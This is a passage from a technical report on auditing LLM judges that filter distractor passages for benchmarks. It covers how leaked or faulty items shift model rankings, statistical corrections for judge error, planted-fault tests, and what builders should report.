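Correcting gold answers can raise or lower scores. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. Relative changes in the scores of 16 agents ranged from −7% to +31%, and their rankings changed significantly.

### When faults change the ranking

Yuan and colleagues show that if two models have the same accuracy on faulty items, those items shrink the gap between the models' scores without changing which one ranks higher. When a share *K* of the items is faulty, the measured gap is 1 − *K* times the true gap. With 18% faulty items, a true lead of 10 points appears as 8.2.

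This assumption is reasonable for a passage that states the answer outright, which almost any model can copy. It fails for indirect leaks, because a more capable model can make inferences that a weaker one cannot. In this invented comparison, model A is better at drawing inferences, but model B is slightly harder to distract:

| | No distractors | Sound distractors | Indirect leaks | Measured, with 18% indirect leaks |
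|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 90% | 49.0% |
| Model B | 70% | 42% | 45% | 42.5% |

Model B should score two points higher than model A with distractors present, but model A scores more than six points higher on the benchmark. Model A leads by 45 points on leaking passages and model B leads by two points on sound ones, so the order reverses once more than 4.3% of the distractors leak the answer.

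Faulty items most easily change the ranking of models with close scores. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude on a cleaned version. Both models were so accurate that faulty questions in the original set had hidden much of the difference between them.

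Faults that affect only some models can do more damage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) studied base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and found that some could write out test questions and answers that were not in the prompt. These leaks came from training data, not passages. Counting the leaked questions as wrong lowered ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models. The other three lost 1.3 to 5.0 points. As explained above, this method overstates how much the leaks inflated scores, but the difference between the models is large.

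Faulty questions often change model rankings little when the models' true scores are far apart. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025), removing 46% of possibly leaked questions from MMLU left the order of the models largely the same, but the models differed in size. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

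Other comparisons can be less stable than rankings. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when the retrieved text is insufficient. The original labels marked some texts as insufficient even though they contained enough to answer, an error similar to accepting a distractor that discloses the answer. When the researchers relabelled the texts with a language model, 75 of 258 comparisons changed sign or statistical significance, and 13 of those 75 changed sign.

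An audit that finds no relevant distractors may still not be enough to defend a ranking. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) defends a reversal in its results with an audit of 100 query-distractor pairs. A language model labelled none of them relevant, 91 not relevant, and nine neither. The researchers had set the acceptable rate of relevant distractors in advance at below 5%. Zero in 100 rules out a rate above 3.6%, but only if the auditing model misses nothing. If it catches 60% of relevant distractors, the true rate could be as high as 6%, above the researchers' limit.

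### When the judge is related to a tested model

A judge's mistakes may also favour some of the tested models. Suppose a judge overlooks a clause that changes Velin's birthplace from Trieste to Udine. A model from the same family may well overlook it too and be marked correct for answering "Trieste", while a more careful model is marked wrong for answering "Udine". Indirect leaks could have the opposite effect. A model with the same gaps in its knowledge as the judge can't use leaks the judge missed, but an unrelated model might.

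Evidence is mixed on whether a model's score changes when a related model filtered or wrote the questions. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes benchmarks from which a model has removed the questions it finds easy. One tested model fell in the rankings when its own pretrained base did the filtering. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a Qwen model wrote some of the wrong answer options, but there was little sign that this affected Qwen models differently from others. When Qwen models answered incorrectly, they chose the expert-written option 21.0% of the time, compared with 22.9% for other models.

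NoisyBench is the most relevant case because Gemini 2.5 Pro served as its generator and judge and was also one of the models tested. Lee and colleagues' scores show no consistent advantage for Gemini. On competition mathematics, hard negatives lowered Gemini's score by 4.5 points, DeepSeek-R1's by 34.6 and gpt-oss-120b's by 3.0. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini lost 14.6 points and the other two lost about 5 each. These differences could easily reflect the models' abilities. To isolate the judge's influence, a researcher would have to filter the same candidates with judges from several families and score the same models on each resulting set.

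## How should the verification be audited and reported?

An audit of the judge needs human labels for both the passages it accepted and those it rejected. If a builder sets the rule after seeing the judge's verdicts, or tests the judge on the passages used to write its prompt, the judge will look better than it is.

### The steps of an audit

1. Write down what counts as a fault, including decisions on hard cases such as the regional capital, the Sorn pair and Udine. If labelling shows that the rule is unclear, revise it and relabel everything.
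2. Set aside one sample of questions for tuning the judge's prompt and another for testing it. Keep all the passages for a question in the same sample, because they often share wording. According to Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tools that use LLM judges rarely keep these two kinds of data apart.
3. Freeze the prompt, run the judge on the test candidates, and sample the accepted and rejected passages separately. The judge usually rejects few passages, so people can often read all of them.
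4. Shuffle the two samples together and hide the verdicts. Annotators who know that the judge accepted a passage will expect it to be sound. Show them the question, the gold answer, any supporting documents and the other distractors for the same question.
5. Have two people label every passage independently as sound, disclosing the answer, changing the answer, or belonging to a defective item.
6. Settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person, still without revealing the judge's verdicts. Keep the original labels, since agreement between the annotators has to be calculated from those.

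Most of the work in an audit is reading. If the passages are 9,000 words long, two people who each read 381 of them at 250 words a minute need about 460 hours in total. A model could save time by highlighting suspicious sentences, but people who read only the highlights will miss any problems the model didn't flag.

### A worked case

Suppose a judge rejects 81 of 3,000 candidate passages, or 2.7%, the same share that NoisyBench's filter removed. People read all 81 and find 49 faulty. They also read a random 300 of the 2,919 accepted passages and find 6 faulty.

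| | Passages | Read | Faulty among those read | Estimated faulty in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 81 | 81 | 49 | 49 |
| Accepted | 2,919 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 58 |

About 58 faulty passages therefore remain among those the judge accepted, or about 52 after removing the 6 that people found. The judge caught 49 of an estimated 107 faults, a sensitivity of about 46%. It wrongly rejected only 32 of roughly 2,893 sound passages, a specificity of about 98.9%. It agrees with people on 97% of all candidates despite missing more than half of the faults.

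The estimate of 58 depends on only six passages, so it is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 6 in 300 runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. To carry it through to sensitivity, the builder repeats the calculation with each end of the interval:

| | Lowest fault rate | Best estimate | Highest fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty share of accepted passages | 0.7% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Faulty passages accepted | About 22 | About 58 | About 125 |
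| Sensitivity | About 70% | 46% | 28% |

The 49 faults among the rejected passages add no sampling error, because people read all of those passages. Reading a larger sample of accepted passages would narrow the interval for sensitivity, but halving its width takes four times as much reading. If people read 1,200 accepted passages and found 24 faulty ones, the interval would still run from about 36% to 57%.

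The annotators can miss faults too, and the overlap between their labels gives some idea of how many. Suppose each found five of the six faults, with four in common. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two such counts by multiplying them and dividing by the overlap. Here the estimated total is 5 × 5 / 4 = 6.25, which suggests that few faults escaped both annotators. If each had found four, with two in common, the estimate would be 8. This method assumes that the annotators miss faults independently, which is optimistic for a leak that depends on knowledge neither of them has.

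### Why a clean sample proves less than it seems to

Suppose people read 100 accepted passages and find nothing wrong. If 3% of all accepted passages were faulty, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. A true rate of 3% would thus produce a clean sample about one time in 20, which is the usual limit for ruling a value out. (The 3.6% given earlier for no faults in 100 is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter.)

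If people find no faults in *n* accepted passages, they can rule out fault rates above about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1% of accepted passages are faulty, they have to read 300 without finding a fault. To show fewer than 0.1%, they have to read 3,000, which is more than were accepted in the worked case.

### Reading more of the suspicious passages

A random sample of accepted passages contains few faults, so reviewers spend most of their time on sound ones. The builder can find more faults by oversampling passages that are likely to leak the answer indirectly. The paired answering test is a good way to choose these passages because it identifies questions a model answers correctly only with the passage. The builder could also use a second judge from another model family to find candidates.

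Suppose such a test flags 200 of the 2,919 accepted passages. People read 100 of the flagged passages and 200 of the others:

| | Passages | Read | Faulty among those read | Estimated faulty in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the answering test | 200 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2,719 | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 14 |

The estimate is 54 faulty passages, or 1.8%. The builder has to calculate it group by group because the raw share (21 faulty passages in 300, or 7%) is almost four times too high. People still read 300 passages, but they now have 21 faults to study instead of 6.

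This design's estimate of 14 faulty passages is imprecise because it depends on a single fault in a sample of 200. The 95% interval for the fault rate reaches 2.8%, which would be about 75 passages. The group that looks safe is so large that it can contain more faults than the suspicious one, so the builder can't neglect it.

### Correcting the fault rate in a new batch

The audit gives the fault rate for the batch that people sampled. If the builder later generates more passages that nobody labels, only the share the judge rejects, *r*, is available. The builder can then estimate the fault rate *p* of the new passages with the Rogan–Gladen formula from the last section, *p* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

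If the judge rejects 3.5% of a new batch, the sensitivity (*s*) and specificity (*c*) from the worked case give an estimated base rate of (0.035 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.456 + 0.989 − 1), or about 5.4%. The two ends of the sensitivity interval give estimates of 3.5% and 8.8%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in specificity or in the rejected share.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that includes every source of uncertainty. In the notation used here, it is

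Var(*p*) ≈ [ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

where *n* is the size of the new batch, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty passages that people labelled. The formula assumes that the builder drew the labelled sound and faulty passages at random. After an audit that sampled by verdict, like the one above, it is safer to resample each group many times by computer and recalculate.

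The correction is unstable when *s* + *c* − 1 is close to zero. It is also unstable when faults are rare and the share of passages rejected is close to the judge's false-alarm rate, 1 − *c*. In the new batch, lowering specificity from 98.9% to 97.9% would reduce the estimated base rate from 5.4% to 3.2%. If the judge had rejected only 1% of the passages, the original specificity of 98.9% would give a negative estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, but that zero is not evidence that the batch contains no faults.

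Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that corrects the judge's rejection rate by addition instead of dividing by *s* + *c* − 1. It takes the judge's rate for the whole batch and adds the human rate minus the judge's rate in a random labelled sample. Suppose the judge rejects 2.7% of a batch. In a random sample of 300 passages, people find 11 faulty (3.7%) and the judge rejects 9 (3.0%). The judge's rate is 0.7 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate of the batch's faulty share is 3.4%.

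A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's figures less weight when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the weight approaches zero when the judge can hardly tell faulty passages from sound ones, so the estimate uses the human labels alone. It is then only as precise as a small human sample, but the judge's errors don't inflate it.

Prediction-powered inference requires a labelled sample that resembles the batch. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that its estimates become biased when the share of positive cases differs between the sample and the batch, as it would if the builder had deliberately added faulty passages to the sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows that difference but requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both.

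That can fail badly when the text comes from a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a case study in which Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology exam questions. The judge's *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A distractor judge's error rates may also change with the generator or the length of the passages, so a builder who changes either needs new labels.

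### Planted faults

Builders can also measure sensitivity by adding known faults to sound passages. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgentSynth* for a model that checks whether computer-use agents have completed their tasks. They started with successful attempts that people had verified and changed them in two ways. Near-miss variants narrowly failed the task, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder. Harmless variants changed something irrelevant, such as window size. The verifier wrongly accepted 12% of the near misses and correctly accepted 94% of the harmless variants.

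The harmless variants matter as much as the near misses, because a judge could catch every planted fault by rejecting anything that looks edited. For the Velin item, a builder could add "Velin was born in the capital of Friuli-Venezia Giulia" to one copy of a long passage and "Velin once lectured in the capital of Friuli-Venezia Giulia" to another. A good judge would reject the first and accept the second. The set would need examples of each kind of disclosure and statements that change the answer, all placed at different points in the passages.

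Planting makes it cheap to test many examples of a rare fault, and builders can reuse the set whenever they change the judge. But planted leaks may be easier to catch than natural ones, for several reasons:

- An inserted sentence may differ from the surrounding text in style or topic.
- The builder can plant only the kinds of leak they have thought of, and has probably described the same kinds in the judge's prompt.
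- Natural leaks are often those that the generator failed to notice while trying to keep the answer hidden. A person who plants a leak chooses a connection that they can already see.
- If a model writes the planted leaks, a related judge is likely to have the knowledge needed to recognise them.

Xie and colleagues give no separate error rate for natural near misses, so their results don't show how large this difference is. It could greatly affect a correction for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge in the worked case catches 88% of planted leaks but only 46% of natural ones. A builder who used 88% as its sensitivity would estimate a base rate of 1.8% instead of 3.6%, and would estimate that 0.2% of accepted passages were faulty, when people had found 2%.

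Poor results on planted faults are more informative than good ones. A judge that misses most of the planted leaks that depend on elimination will probably miss natural ones too. But even when a judge catches every planted leak of this kind, people still have to read a random sample of the passages it accepts.

### Can the judge replace an annotator?

For researchers who want a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace human annotators, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted annotator does. The researcher also checks whether the omitted annotator agrees with them at least as well as the judge does.

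The judge beats an annotator if its share of items is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance of 10 to 20 percentage points, which the judge gets because it is cheaper than a person. It passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

A judge that catches no faults can pass this test when faults are rare. Suppose three annotators correctly label 100 passages, of which three are faulty, and the judge accepts every passage. The judge does at least as well as the omitted annotator on 97% of the passages, while each annotator does at least as well as the judge on 100%. The judge is three points behind, so it passes easily if the test allows a gap of 10 points.

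Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest weighting the items so that each label has the same total weight. The judge's share then drops to 50% and the judge fails. But with only three faulty passages, the weighted test provides about as much information as 12 ordinary items, so builders still need to find more faulty passages.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which different people can label different items. Each item needs at least three human labels. The test replaces one of them with the judge's label and measures how much agreement falls, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. In the example above, alpha would fall from 1 to 0.49, and the judge would fail without any reweighting. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised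 this to 95 (47%). Results depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of annotation is weak evidence that the judge would pass on another.

Both tests can help a builder choose a judge, but neither estimates how many faults are left in a benchmark, so they don't replace the table of errors from an audit.

### How four papers report their checks

Four recent papers, none of them about distractor passages, show how much the form of a report affects what readers can learn from it.

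| Paper | What the judge checks | Comparison | Published result | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ANCHOR* | Whether an agent completed a desktop task | 100 recordings labelled by people | 87% agreement, interval 79.0% to 92.2% | Not reported |
| *D3-Gym* | Whether a program's output is valid | 52 outputs labelled by one author | Precision 1.00, recall 0.87 | None of 21 or 22 |
| *MKA* | Whether an agent's finished work meets set criteria | 50 tasks, each labelled by three experts | False passes and false fails, with intervals | 7.1%, interval 3.6% to 11.4% |
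| *From Procedures to Permissions* | Whether an agent's work is correct and respects its permissions | 100 recordings judged by a second model | 91% agreement | Unknown |

In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid the verifier's predictions from the annotators and published a confidence interval, which many papers omit. But they drew the sample "after verification", which could mean it contained only recordings the verifier had accepted. In that case, all 13 disagreements are failures the verifier missed, and about 230 of the 1,777 recordings in the finished dataset may be faulty. If the sample also included rejected recordings, some of the 13 may be false alarms. Reporting how many accepted and rejected recordings were in the sample would settle this.

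*D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge, GPT-5.2, disagreed with the human annotator on 4 of 52 outputs, all of them good outputs that the judge rejected. The paper counts good outputs as positives, so its recall of 0.87 is what this report calls specificity. Precision was perfect, meaning that the annotator found no faults in the outputs the judge accepted.

Moussa and colleagues conclude that the judge does not let low-quality outputs into the dataset. However, their figures imply that it accepted only 26 or 27 of the 52, and finding no faults in a sample that small is compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 13%.

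The paper documents the pipeline itself better. It includes the prompts and gives the number of tasks left after each stage: 5,111 candidates, 1,586 after a check for real data, 1,263 that ran successfully and 565 that the judge accepted. Readers can calculate from these counts that the judge rejected 55% of the tasks it checked.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful error report of the four. It compares GPT-6 Luna's verdicts with the majority verdicts of three experts, who graded each piece of work against detailed criteria. The judge wrongly passed 2.4% of all criteria and wrongly failed 1.4%, a total error rate of 3.8%. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed.

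These last two rates are the ones to reuse, because they correspond to a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 97.9%. The overall error of 3.8% applies only to that sample, which the researchers balanced so that people had marked about a third of the criteria as failed.

Singh and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks, because criteria for the same task are related. A builder with several distractors per question has to resample whole questions for the same reason. If one ambiguous question spoils all five of its distractors, those distractors are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

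*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) compares its judge, GLM-5.2, with another model, GPT-6 Sol, on 100 recordings drawn before filtering. Sampling before filtering is good practice because it includes recordings that the judge rejects. The two models agreed 91% of the time, so switching from one to the other would not change most verdicts, but agreement can't show how often both are wrong. The paper cites this result to support using a model as the filter, but that claim would need to be tested against human labels.

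It does give rejection counts by reason. The judge rejected 1,542 of 4,413 recordings, including 895 for an incorrect or incomplete result and 129 for opening protected files. It also explains that one recording can fail for more than one reason, so readers know not to add the counts.

### What to publish

Builders who follow the audit above will already have most of the material that readers need. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offer general checklists for papers that use LLM judges. For a distractor benchmark, a complete report would include:

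- The exact version of the generator and the judge, the dates of the runs, and settings such as reasoning mode. A name like "GPT-4o" covers several versions.
- The full prompts and the written rule that annotators followed, including its decisions on hard cases.
- What the judge saw: whether it had the gold answer, the supporting documents and the other distractors, whether the pipeline shortened any passages, and whether the judge worked in the same conversation as the generator.
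- The number of candidates and the number rejected by each check, with consistency and disclosure counted separately. If the generator could redraft, give the counts per draft.
- A table of errors with all four counts, a statement of what counts as a positive, and the method of sampling. Weighted samples need the size of each group as well as the number read.
- Agreement between the annotators before they discussed their labels, along with who they were and what they could see.
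- Confidence intervals for sensitivity, specificity and the fault rate among accepted passages, with any correction named. Results from planted faults belong in a separate table.
- The rejected passages, with the judge's reasons, so that others can apply a different rule or check whether the filter removed the hardest distractors. If the test set has to stay private, a small public sample still helps. Singh and colleagues keep their 200 tasks private but released ten others in full.
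- The faulty passages that people found among those the judge had accepted, and the kinds of planted fault it missed.
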